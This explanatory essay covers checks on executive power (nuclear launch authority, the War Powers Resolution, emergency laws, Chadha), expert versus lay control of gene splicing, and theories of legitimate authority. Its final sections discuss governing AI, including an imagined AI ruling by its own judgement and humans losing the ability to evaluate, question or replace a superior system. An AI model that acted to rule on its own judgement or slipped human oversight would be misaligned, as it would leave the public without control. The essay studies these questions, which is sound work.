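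When the president acts against the will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb", because he has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the same subject. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had set out other ways to deal with strikes.

Jackson called the grouping somewhat oversimplified. One weakness is that it depends on what Congress intended, which Congress often has not said. Congress had never forbidden the president to seize steel mills, for example. Jackson inferred that it opposed the seizure from the procedures it had enacted, while Vinson took the programmes it had funded as a sign of support.

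In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court counted Congress's silence in the president's favour. To free the American hostages in Tehran, the government had agreed to halt claims against Iran in American courts and send them to an international tribunal. No statute authorised that step, but the Court upheld it, partly because Congress had long tolerated similar settlements. On this approach, the more often Congress fails to object, the more power a president can claim. Justice William Rehnquist, a former clerk to Jackson, wrote that presidential actions fall along a spectrum rather than neatly into Jackson's three categories.

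The categories also leave open which powers belong to the president alone, and a president who has such a power can win even in the third category. Jackson's example of a president losing in that category was Roosevelt's attempt to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court abandoned the precedent from that case in June 2026.

For a court to stop a president, somebody also has to sue in time. The steel companies were rich, had an obvious injury and got a final ruling in 55 days. Judges have usually declined to hear lawsuits that members of Congress bring against a war. Lawyers still begin with Jackson's categories whenever a president claims a new power, as they did in 2026 in disputes over the release of AI models. But the categories constrain a president least when events move faster than a court can rule.

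### One person's order

Nuclear war is the clearest case of that. After Truman's order of August 10, 1945, officials spent several years working out how a president would decide to use the bomb again, and they consistently avoided giving anyone else a say.

In December 1950 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington, worried that Truman might use atomic weapons in Korea. Truman promised not to consider using them without consulting Attlee first. Arneson told the Truman Library that Acheson then took Truman aside with a few colleagues and reminded him that he had always said no one could interfere with his decisions. Republicans in Congress were already angry. To replace the promise, Arneson wrote two sentences for the joint statement, in which Truman said he hoped never to have to use the bomb and wished to keep Attlee informed.

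American officials also disagreed among themselves about whom the president should consult. The National Security Council's *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952) set out how he might best get advice before deciding on the use of atomic weapons. Acheson had proposed that the president hear from the State Department, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, but the Joint Chiefs objected because they thought this put someone between them and the president. Eventually it was settled that the Joint Chiefs would make their recommendation directly to him and that he could then consult anyone he liked. "He could talk to the doorman if he wanted", Arneson said. The president was entitled to advice but did not have to follow it.

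The modern procedure keeps that principle. A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase that holds the attack options and a means of communication. If there is time, the president confers with the secretary of defense and senior commanders. The president then chooses an option and reads officers at the Pentagon a code from a card to prove who is speaking. The officers send an encrypted order to the crews of missiles, submarines or bombers. Neither the secretary of defense nor Congress has to agree.

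At the lower levels, everything takes two people. For example, two officers must turn keys to launch a land-based missile. This rule protects against an unauthorised launch, but an order from the president is authorised. The officers who receive it check that it is genuine, but judging whether it is wise is not part of their job. They must refuse a clearly illegal order. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that he would have questioned such an order, but when a senator asked what would happen next, he did not know exactly.

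The argument for leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to one person is speed. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine offshore may take less than half that. Once officers have detected an attack, checked the warning and reached the president, he may have less than ten minutes to decide. An enemy would have more reason to strike first if it believed it could catch American leaders still arguing. Giving the decision to a single elected leader also keeps it away from soldiers, but fear of delay has led to exceptions. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower secretly authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him.

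The case for a second key is that one person may be drunk, ill, enraged or mistaken. In August 1974, in the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger told commanders to check any unusual order from the White House with him, though he had no clear legal right to do so. A stable president could also be misled by a false warning. In November 1979, a training tape run by mistake on a warning computer showed a massive Soviet attack, and officers had to check other sensors to establish that it was not real.

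Requiring a second person to agree to a nuclear launch would reduce the risk of an unjustified launch but increase the risk of failing to make a justified one. Suppose that a president would order a launch in 1 of every 100 cases where it was unjustified, and fail to order one in 5 of every 100 cases where it was justified. If a second person with the same error rates also had to agree, and the two judged independently, unjustified launches would fall from 1% to 0.01%. Failures to make a justified launch would rise from 5% to nearly 10%. Anyone who thinks a mistaken nuclear war is much worse than a failure to retaliate should accept that trade-off. These figures are invented, however, and the benefit depends heavily on the two people judging independently. Two people looking at the same false warning may make the same mistake, and an official whom the president chose and can dismiss may simply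 agree.

Most proposals for a second key therefore cover only the first use of nuclear weapons, when the president chooses the timing and a delay of minutes seldom matters. In 2018 the political scientist Richard Betts and the lawyer Matthew Waxman proposed requiring the secretary of defense to certify that such an order is valid and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. The president can fire both officials. A bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu goes further and would forbid first use unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorised it. Opponents answer that this would weaken American promises to defend allies, and that Congress has no authority to take tactical decisions away from the commander in chief. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether Congress has that authority, and it is hard to imagine a case that would let it do so before a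 first use.

### Time limits on wars and emergencies

In the 1970s, after Vietnam and the Watergate scandal, Congress tried to recover powers that it had let presidents accumulate. It relied more on deadlines, reporting requirements and legislative vetoes than on prohibitions. A legislative veto let Congress block an executive action without passing a new law.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973, which Congress passed over Nixon's veto, requires a president who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war to report to Congress within 48 hours. Unless Congress approves, the president must end the operation within 60 days, or 90 if the troops need more time to withdraw safely. Under section 5(c), Congress could also order the forces out sooner by a concurrent resolution, which requires a simple majority in both houses and does not go to the president.

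The National Emergencies Act of 1976 regulates the powers that become available when a president declares an emergency. A Senate committee had found that four declared emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that about 470 statutes gave presidents extra powers during an emergency. Under the Act, a president must formally declare an emergency and name the statutes he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress was to consider every six months whether to end the emergency, and could end it at any time by concurrent resolution.

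The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, grants the most important of these powers. After declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" largely from abroad, a president can freeze foreign property and prohibit transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Congress meant the Act to be narrower than the wartime law that presidents had been using in peacetime. The Supreme Court held in 2026 that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

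In practice the emergencies have lasted for years. President Jimmy Carter first used IEEPA in November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and his successors were still renewing that emergency more than four decades later. Presidents have also used the Act to control technology. The law on exports of sensitive goods lapsed for most of the years from 1994 to 2018, and presidents kept the export rules in force by declaring an emergency and renewing it annually. This was an odd use of the word "emergency", since the problem was largely that Congress had not renewed a statute, but few people objected because Congress wanted the controls too.

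### What *Chadha* took away

Jagdish Chadha, who was born in Kenya, came to the United States to study and stayed after his visa ran out. An immigration judge allowed him to remain because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. Congress had let the executive make such exceptions but had kept a "legislative veto", which allowed either house to cancel them. In December 1975 the House of Representatives cancelled Chadha's exception without a recorded vote.

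In *INS v. Chadha*, on June 23, 1983, the Supreme Court struck down the House's veto by 7 to 2. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House had changed a person's legal rights, which is a legislative act and so has to pass both houses and go to the president. The House's resolution had done neither. Two weeks later the Court affirmed a decision against a veto that required both houses, which made it clear that a resolution passed by both still had to go to the president.

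Justice Byron White objected that the ruling undermined nearly 200 statutes. He argued that Congress could not foresee every use of the powers it delegated, and that the legislative veto had let it delegate broadly while keeping some control. Without the veto, he said, Congress would have to write impossibly detailed laws or give up control to the executive. Burger answered that a procedure can be convenient and still be unconstitutional.

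White's warning fits the emergency laws well. In 1976 and 1977 Congress had given the president wide powers on the understanding that it could take them back by simple majority. After *Chadha* the president still had those powers, but Congress could no longer take them back that way. In 1985 it amended the National Emergencies Act so that Congress can end an emergency only by joint resolution, which the president can veto like any other bill. It left section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution in place. Some lawyers argue that the section is still valid, because when Congress orders troops home from a war it never authorised, it is not withdrawing any power it had delegated. Presidents have not accepted this argument, and no court has ruled on it.

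### How 34 senators can keep a power alive

A president who wants to keep an emergency power will veto a resolution ending it. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators if every member votes, so either 146 representatives or 34 senators can block the override and leave the power in place.

Before *Chadha*, 218 representatives and 51 senators could have ended it against the president's wishes. The 34 senators needed to sustain a veto could in theory come from the 17 smallest states, which have about 7% of the population. They are more likely to come from the president's own party, which has held at least 34 Senate seats ever since the ruling. So a bare majority and a willing president can create a power, but removing it against a later president's will takes a large majority drawn from both parties.

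Congress faced this obstacle in 2019, after President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border so that he could spend military construction money on a wall that Congress had declined to fund in full. Both houses voted to end the emergency, by 245 to 182 and 59 to 41, with 12 Republican senators in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the number needed, and the emergency continued. A few weeks later the Senate failed to override his veto of a resolution to end American support for the Saudi war in Yemen.

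The war with Iran, which Trump began on February 28, 2026 without a vote of Congress, was a harder test of the 1973 law. On June 3 the House voted 215 to 208 for a resolution directing him to end it. Two weeks earlier, when the resolution looked likely to pass, Republican leaders had sent members home early for a recess, according to NPR's *House passes war powers resolution directing Trump to end hostilities with Iran* (2026). The Senate agreed on June 23 by 50 to 48, on its tenth vote about the war, with four Republicans in favour and two absent. This was the first time both houses had used a concurrent resolution under the 1973 law to direct an end to an unauthorised war, according to DeCamp's *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution* (2026), published by the campaigning site Antiwar.com.

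The resolution did not go to Trump, so he could not veto it, but most observers regarded it as nonbinding for the same reason, according to Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026). Trump would have vetoed a binding joint resolution, and none of the votes on Iran came near the number needed to override a veto.

| Vote | For and against | Two thirds of those voting | Short by |
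|---|---|---|---|
| House, border emergency (override), March 2019 | 248–181 | 286 | 38 |
| Senate, Yemen (override), May 2019 | 53–45 | 66 | 13 |
| House, Iran, June 3, 2026 | 215–208 | 282 | 67 |
| Senate, Iran, June 23, 2026 | 50–48 | 66 | 16 |
| House, Iran, September 15, 2026 | 220–204 | 283 | 63 |

Even the simple majority in the Senate lasted only a day. Trump berated Republican senators over lunch on June 24, and late that night the Senate voted again and rejected a war powers resolution to appease him (PBS News' *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them* (2026)). The House voted against the war again in July and September. By then the fighting had lasted well over six months, and seven Republicans had joined the Democrats, according to the Associated Press' *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026). In November the Senate defeated another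 resolution from the House by 51 to 48 (The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*). Congress has never used the 1973 law to force an unwilling president to stop fighting.

The votes may have had some political effect. The June resolution passed during a ceasefire, while the two governments were negotiating, and it showed both that support for the war was thin. Trump evidently cared enough about the Senate vote to get it reversed. But the resolution did not bring the troops home, which is what Congress had intended such a resolution to do when it passed the law.

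Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and some want to force an end to the Iran war, but CBS News' *Democrats want to force Trump to end the Iran war* found no clear plan for doing so. Overriding a veto would still take two-thirds of each house, and Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, sees no straightforward way for them to end the war.

Congress's best instrument may be money, because a president needs a new law to get more of it and either house can refuse to pass one. In June 1973 Nixon vetoed a ban on spending for the bombing of Cambodia, and the House failed to override him. But the government needed new funds by the end of the month, and to get them Nixon accepted a ban starting August 15. Withholding money works best against something expensive, such as a war that costs between $2 billion and $3 billion a month, and much less well against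 a power that costs the government almost nothing to use, such as an order forbidding companies to export a technology.

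## From 1975: the argument over experts and elected politicians

While Congress was trying to win back powers from the president in the 1970s, biologists and their neighbours were arguing about whether politicians should control the new technology of gene splicing or leave it to the people who understood it. In gene splicing, also known as recombinant DNA technology, researchers cut a piece of DNA out of one organism, join it to DNA from another and usually grow the combination in bacteria.

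In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned him to object that the virus's genes might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists came to share the worry. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee under Berg asked researchers to suspend some kinds of gene splicing, and they did so voluntarily.

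### Asilomar and Cambridge

About 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes four disorderly days that ended in a hurried vote before lunch. A large majority agreed to resume work with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had wanted to lift the pause without such detailed restrictions.

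In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the scientists matched each class of experiment with a level of containment according to its estimated risk. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they had to work behind air locks, shower on the way out and use bacteria that could grow only in the laboratory. A few experiments, such as splicing genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous microbes, had to wait.

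Nobody at Asilomar represented the public, although journalists attended and several lawyers spoke. The lawyers warned that the government would insist on a say. In Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter demanding public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it. The day after the conference, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, adopted the scientists' statement as binding interim rules for laboratories with federal money, without a vote by any elected politician.

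The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, was less willing to leave the matter to scientists. NIH had by then settled on four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, with restricted access and air pressure low enough to keep microbes from drifting out. After two crowded hearings, the council voted 5 to 4 in July 1976 for a three-month "good faith" halt to P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). It later extended the halt by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

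The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. Some people wanted a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted scientists. Sullivan (1976) told the council that a quarrel among scientists had caused the problem, and that he would struggle to find knowledgeable scientists who had not already made up their minds. He chose nine residents, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun and a public health nurse. The board had some expertise, since the city's health commissioner chaired it at first and another member was a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, but none of the nine did research in biology.

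The members met twice a week for about four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day. In December they unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules, with some additions. Mayor Alfred Vellucci still wanted a complete ban. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that when the council rejected the ban, he joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's proposals.

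The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to train their staff, test new organisms for resistance to antibiotics and report unusual illnesses among workers. Each institution's safety committee had to include a community member from outside the institution. A new city committee would review every proposal and inspect laboratories, and the city could fine violators $200 a day or close them down. Experiments graded more dangerous than P3 remained illegal.

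The feared epidemics never came. NIH began to relax its rules substantially at the end of 1978, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so its ordinance evidently did not drive researchers away. Fredrickson warns against judging Asilomar by the later absence of accidents, because nobody there could have foreseen it, and the same warning applies to Cambridge. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* reports that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, two eminent Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research, both praised the board, which is better evidence of how well it worked.

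The board had some advantages that other lay bodies might lack. It had to decide only whether P3 research might harm public health in the city, not whether people should be altering genes at all, and it could adapt rules that NIH had already drafted. Science for the People complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides at the council's hearings. Still, scientists supplied the evidence, ordinary citizens examined it and the elected council kept the final decision, and this division of work seems to have served the city well.

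### Dahl on guardianship

Nuclear weapons policy had nothing like the Cambridge board. In 1953 Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, wrote that democratic politics was not working well for decisions about atomic energy (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). In his 1985 book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*, he examined the main alternative, guardianship, which is rule by those thought to know best instead of by those elected.

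In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture in Chile that he drew from the book, Dahl (1985) began with the case for guardians. Most citizens cannot assess the safety of a reactor or the proper rules for gene splicing. Decisions about nuclear weapons are at least as complex and could kill far more people. So it may seem wiser to entrust such decisions to guardians, a trained elite. They would need to understand what is good for the public, know the technical means of achieving it, and have enough virtue to pursue it instead of their own advantage. They would not have to be perfect, only good enough by human standards. Corrupt regimes have often used this argument as an excuse, but Dahl did not think that refuted it, since democracy would also look bad if judged by its abuses.

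He then turned to the questions nuclear planners have to answer. Can a nuclear war ever be justified? May a country threaten one to prevent it? If its own cities have already been destroyed, should it destroy the enemy's? Which targets may it choose, and when would surrender be better than fighting on?

Technical knowledge helps with parts of these questions. A planner can estimate how many civilians would die in an attack on military bases, and in a German war game of 1962 the estimate was 10 to 15 million. Whether any aim could justify that many deaths is a moral question. Even how much risk is acceptable depends partly on values. People have to judge how good or bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is, and decide whether they care more about getting the best result or avoiding the worst. Dahl saw no reason to think the small circle of nuclear planners was especially good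 at this, and he suspected their work might even dull their moral sense. Their technical judgements were also less reliable than they looked, because they had so little evidence about how a nuclear war would go that they had to rely on impressions and intuition.

This argument is strongest when people disagree about values. At Asilomar they disagreed mostly about facts, above all whether the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into a dangerous germ. In 1977 specialists concluded that this was not a serious hazard, which left much less to dispute between people who would have accepted very different levels of risk. If a society can tell which questions are factual, it loses little by deferring to experts on them.

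Dahl's reasoning does not support giving authority to presidents either. Winning an election does not prove moral insight, and the planners he criticised already worked for elected leaders. He therefore aimed his remedies at citizens. In *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia*, Dahl (1987) agreed that wiser leaders would be welcome, but pointed out that improving leaders does not make ordinary citizens perform any better. He wanted people to be able to judge an issue for themselves, or at least to judge the terms on which they could safely delegate it. Citizens who delegate a decision on such terms can take it back, which they could not do under guardianship.

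His best-known proposal was the "minipopulus", a body of about a thousand randomly selected citizens who would study one issue for perhaps a year. They would meet by telecommunications, call witnesses, consult specialists and publish their conclusions. One group might choose which issues the others took up. The groups would advise the legislature without replacing it. Cambridge's board resembled a small minipopulus, except that Sullivan picked its members himself.

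The remedy has gaps. A minipopulus would inform only its thousand or so members, so most voters would still have to take its conclusions on trust. Whoever writes the briefing papers would gain real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. A government would also be very unlikely to share its target lists with a thousand strangers, so a minipopulus could probably debate only the broad policy on the subject that worried Dahl most.

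### What gives anyone the right to rule

Dahl's objections to guardians do not show why elected politicians should have authority. Showing that requires an account of legitimacy in the normative sense, meaning the right to rule. Joseph Raz, Thomas Christiano and David Estlund have given the best-known modern accounts, starting from quite different premises.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz began with the reasons people already have. The head of a biology laboratory has a strong reason not to infect the neighbours, with or without a law. Raz argued that an authority should base its orders on such reasons, and that it has authority over her if she would act on them better by obeying it than by following her own judgement. When she obeys, she lets the order replace her own weighing of the case. If she added it to her other considerations instead, she would bring back the mistakes that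 obedience was meant to avoid. Raz later added the condition that acting rightly in the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. This excludes choosing a spouse, for example, even if someone else would choose better.

Governments often pass Raz's test because they can coordinate people. The heads of ten laboratories may all be willing to pause dangerous work if the others do, but none can be sure the others will. An enforceable order to all ten lets each do what they already thought best.

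But the test does not refer to elections. A competent health ministry in a dictatorship could pass it, and an elected leader who understood less than the scientists could fail it. Authority would also vary from person to person, since a leading virologist has less reason than a florist to defer to the health minister about viruses. Stephen Darwall objects that the test grants authority too easily. A person might save more for retirement by doing whatever a shrewd financial adviser recommends, but that does not entitle the adviser to give orders.

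Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) starts from the premise that everyone's interests matter equally. People disagree about how to advance those interests, and their judgement tends to be biased towards their own position and experience. If a wise minority ruled, everyone else would have to take its fairness on trust, and would have good reason to suspect that it had mistaken its own interests for society's. Christiano therefore argued for public equality, which requires institutions to treat people as equals in a way those people can see. An equal vote does this even for the losing side. Someone who overrides the result because he thinks he knows better is treating his own judgement as worth more than other people's. A majority would violate the same principle if it took away a minority's votes or basic liberties.

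Citizens cannot vote on everything, so Christiano proposed that they choose society's aims and leave the means largely to politicians and experts. This is an attractive way to reconcile expertise with equality, but it works less well if aims and means are hard to separate, as Dahl found they were in judgments about nuclear risks. It also requires citizens to know roughly what is going on. The atomic bomb project was funded in secret, so it fails Christiano's test even though an elected president approved it.

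In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund accepted that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people are better at finding them. But he held that nobody may rule others on grounds that some of them could reasonably reject, and that any list of the wisest people would provoke reasonable objections. Tossing a coin would avoid those objections, but it would get the answer right only by chance. Democracy, he argued, is acceptable to all reasonable points of view and also tends to do better than chance. He thought a law could therefore bind even a voter who correctly thinks it mistaken, much as a jury's verdict stands although juries make mistakes.

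Much of this argument depends on what counts as a "reasonable" objection. If a citizen can reasonably object to rule by the best informed, it is not obvious why an anarchist cannot reasonably object to rule by the majority. Estlund answers that without any shared procedure, serious problems would go unsolved. That is plausible for a technology that could kill many people, since they could die before everyone agreed on what to do.

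### Brennan's case for rule by the competent

Jason Brennan thinks that democracy fails when judged by its record. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he asked readers to imagine a defendant whose jurors had ignored the evidence, misunderstood it or convicted out of prejudice. Most people would agree that the verdict was unjust and that nobody should enforce it. Brennan inferred that people have a right not to have high-stakes decisions imposed on them by incompetent or ill-intentioned bodies. Electorates often violate this right, he argued, because a single vote almost never changes the result, so voters have little reason to learn the facts or correct their biases.

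He preferred "epistocracy", in which political power depends partly on knowledge. One version would require voters to pass a test, and another would give extra votes to people who passed one. In a third, citizens would state their preferences, give their demographic details and take a quiz. Statisticians would then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had been well informed.

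Estlund had already named a mistake he saw in many such proposals, the "expert/boss fallacy", which is to assume that expertise alone gives someone the right to give orders. A doctor may know what a patient ought to eat, but this does not give her the right to control what he eats.

Brennan replies that he never claimed experts have a right to rule. He claimed only that the incompetent have no right to rule anyone, and that this is a reason to take power away from them. The reply has some force, since people object to an incompetent juror without thinking that a law professor should decide every case. But once the incompetent lose their votes, the remaining voters will rule over them, so Estlund's demand for a justification still applies.

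Estlund also had the practical worry that the best-educated citizens, who differ from the rest in income, race, sex and experience, might share blind spots that cancel out the benefit of their knowledge. Brennan's statistical version is meant to correct for this, but it would still give great power to whoever wrote the quiz. Officials in the American South long used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Brennan can fairly answer that real democracies have behaved badly too, and that the two systems should be compared as they would actually work. No modern country has tried the kind of epistocracy he describes, so most of the evidence is about democracy.

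Elected leaders gain little from either side of this dispute. Brennan's argument implies that a president who decides ignorantly or in bad faith has no more right to be obeyed than an ignorant electorate. In Estlund's view, even a wise president's authority comes from the procedure rather than the wisdom. Whether politicians are more competent than other people is an empirical question.

### The jury theorem

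Brennan and Estlund disagree partly about whether groups of ordinary people decide well. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the conditions under which a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter. Suppose three people choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each picks the correct one 60% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for each person alone.

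If each is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352, so the group is right less often than any one member. Larger groups magnify both effects.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 17 | 80.1% | 19.9% |
| 101 | about 98% | about 2% |

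An expert who is right 80% of the time would therefore beat three voters of the better kind but lose very slightly to 17 of them. Brennan's argument depends mainly on whether the average voter is better or worse than a coin toss. He thinks that voters consistently err in the same direction on some subjects, where a larger electorate would be more likely to go wrong.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. It fails when people copy one another, rely on the same source or share a bias. Suppose that voters all follow a single newspaper half the time and judge independently the other half, and that the newspaper and each voter are right 60% of the time. Even with a million voters, the majority would be right only about 80% of the time, because it would almost always be right when they judged independently but only 60% of the time when they followed the newspaper. Much the same would happen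 if most voters consulted the same AI system.

Legislators' judgements may not be independent either. If 435 representatives vote as two party leaders tell them to, their votes reflect only two judgements. Open discussion can make each member better informed, but it can also spread one member's mistake to all the others. The nine members of the Cambridge board met for months before their unanimous vote, so they did not reach their conclusions independently.

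The theorem also assumes that there are just two options and that one is correct. These assumptions fit the question of whether a strain of bacteria can survive in the gut much better than the question of how much risk to accept for the sake of a cure. Estlund thought the conditions so unlikely to hold in politics that he titled a chapter of his book "The Irrelevance of the Jury Theorem". He relied instead on the weaker claim that public discussion helps democracies avoid the worst disasters. Even if the theorem does apply, it supports decisions by electorates, assemblies and citizens' panels, not by a president acting alone.

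### Whether anyone has chosen AI

In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alex Pascal, a former adviser to President Biden, applied the idea of equal control to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as a system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. They argued that building AGI is a choice that will profoundly affect everyone, and that in a democracy the people should make such choices together, but that a few people at a few companies were making this one. Governments were debating how to make AGI safer, but no public had decided whether it wanted AGI.

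One objection is that no public voted for electricity or the internet either. In a free society people may generally build what the law does not forbid, and a legislature that dislikes the result can change the law. Lazar and Pascal would reverse this presumption for AGI because the stakes are high, and they cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back. Their argument is fairly convincing about who should decide, but it does not show what the public would decide, and the fact that the public has not chosen a technology does not mean it has rejected it.

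They also distinguished democratic inputs from democratic control. When a company consults the public about how its AI should behave, the company still decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. Billions of dollars of investment will tend to determine the rest. The same criticism applies to a government that consults a citizens' panel, such as a future minipopulus, and ignores it. Lazar and Pascal wanted strong democratic oversight of private companies and a well-funded public alternative to them. They wrote of the people governing "at least through our representatives", which suggests legislation more than a private agreement between a president and a company's chief executive.

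Lazar and Pascal also feared that people would gradually hand over governing to AGI because it did the work better. Some people might welcome this. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31% in Britain, 40% in the United States and above 75% in China. Respondents may have been expressing irritation with politicians more than a considered wish for artificial ones, but the results make it harder to assume that everyone values human rule for its own sake.

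Lechterman tests the main defences of democracy against an imaginary "algocrat", an AI that rules according to its own judgement of justice and the common good. Someone who values democracy only for its good results would have to accept the algocrat if it produced better ones, and Lechterman thinks they would even have a moral duty to do so. Someone who values democracy because they object to social hierarchy might also have to accept it, since the algocrat would not live among people as a privileged member of society. Autonomy holds up best as a defence. People want to see the world they live in as partly their own work, and an algocrat's laws would not be their work, however good. Lechterman admits it is unclear how much this matters compared with a dramatic reduction in injustice.

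The argument from equality may be stronger than Lechterman allows. The people who build the algocrat, maintain it and decide when to replace it would have far more power than everyone else. Even if no humans were privileged, Christiano's version would also require that citizens be able to see that they are being treated as equals, and they might have no way of checking that.

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of authority assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers, for example, but with the help of staff economists they can tell whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and replace them. Even Raz, who did not require people to understand an authority's reasoning, required them to be able to judge its record.

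Rost then imagines an AI system that far exceeds every human institution but has a limited legal mandate, which people can revoke. He assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job. Its reasoning may still be opaque, meaning that people lack the tools to inspect it, though better tools might solve that. It might also be incomprehensible, so that people could inspect every step and still not follow it, and Rost thinks no tool would solve this.

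He tests the arrangement against six requirements and finds that it fails at least four of them for reasons that better technology alone would not remove. He also finds that several safeguards that seem independent fail together. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders. With a vastly superior AI, however, explanation, questioning and replacement all depend on humans' ability to evaluate what the system is doing, so if people lose that ability, they lose all three safeguards.

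A critic could say that Rost built his conclusion into his requirements, which come from theories about humans governing humans. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same requirements, which is some evidence against this charge. He also suggests giving AI authority only where people can check the results, and having several systems check one another. Lazar and Pascal doubt the idea of systems checking one another, because they think democracy requires people to be in control. They also cite decades of experience with automation, in which human supervisors failed to intervene when it mattered.

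A milder version of the problem could arise without anyone giving an AI legal powers. A president might rely on an AI adviser whose proposals neither the president nor the staff could evaluate. Voters could still remove the president, but they would be removing someone who had not really made the decisions.

### Elected leaders or only elections

These arguments support elections much more than they support any particular elected leader. For Christiano and Estlund, equal votes give authority to a procedure, and they do so at least as well when the result is a law passed by a legislature as when it is a president's order. A legislature also has members from the losing parties, who can object in public before the decision. Raz's argument supports whoever can solve the problem, which may be a president, a parliament or an unelected agency. Dahl's argument supports making citizens better informed.

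The classic case for a single leader dates from 1788, when Alexander Hamilton argued in the seventieth of the *Federalist* essays, a series defending the new American constitution, that one person can act faster than a committee and keep secrets better. He added that voters know whom to blame, whereas the members of a committee can blame one another. These are real advantages, and they fit well with Raz's point about coordination. When a dangerous system is already spreading, people who need an order may be better served by an adequate one today than an excellent one next month.

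But secrecy keeps voters from holding leaders responsible. They could not blame Roosevelt for a bomb they had never heard of. American presidents in their second term will not face the voters again in any case. Elections also come after the decision, so they are a much better safeguard when the next government can undo what the last one did. Reversibility was also one of Henry Smyth's reasons for opposing the hydrogen bomb. And every electorate leaves out most of the people such a weapon could kill, which *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* gives as a reason why no single country can govern nuclear weapons democratically.

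An elected leader therefore has the strongest claim to decide alone when a decision is urgent, public and reversible. The decision whether to build a transformative technology is usually less urgent, often begins in secret and may be impossible to undo. There is a better case for putting that decision to a vote of the legislature, ideally after a body like the Cambridge board has examined the evidence in public. Legislators may still vote as their party leaders tell them to, but they have to do so publicly.

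## From 2005: how much leaders matter and how well they decide

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied the risks of advanced AI, asked whether the world's most powerful people in government and business would cope well with the arrival of human-level AI if nobody made a special effort to help them. He doubted they would, but he also set out a case for optimism, whose basic structure came from the researcher Carl Shulman. Neither man was committed to that case.

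The case has three steps. Human-level AI will probably give visible signs of its approach. If it does, elites will probably take safety measures. If they take those measures, they will probably get through the transition safely.

Each step has some support. Governments have taken effective measures against asteroids and put large resources into climate change. An AI disaster would also endanger politicians and their families, so even selfish leaders have a reason to prevent one. Machine vision, speech recognition and game-playing had mostly improved smoothly, which suggested that human-level AI would not arrive without warning. Leaders who cannot judge the science themselves can still find good advice with simple rules, such as listening to Nobel laureates, and early AI systems might help make later ones safe.

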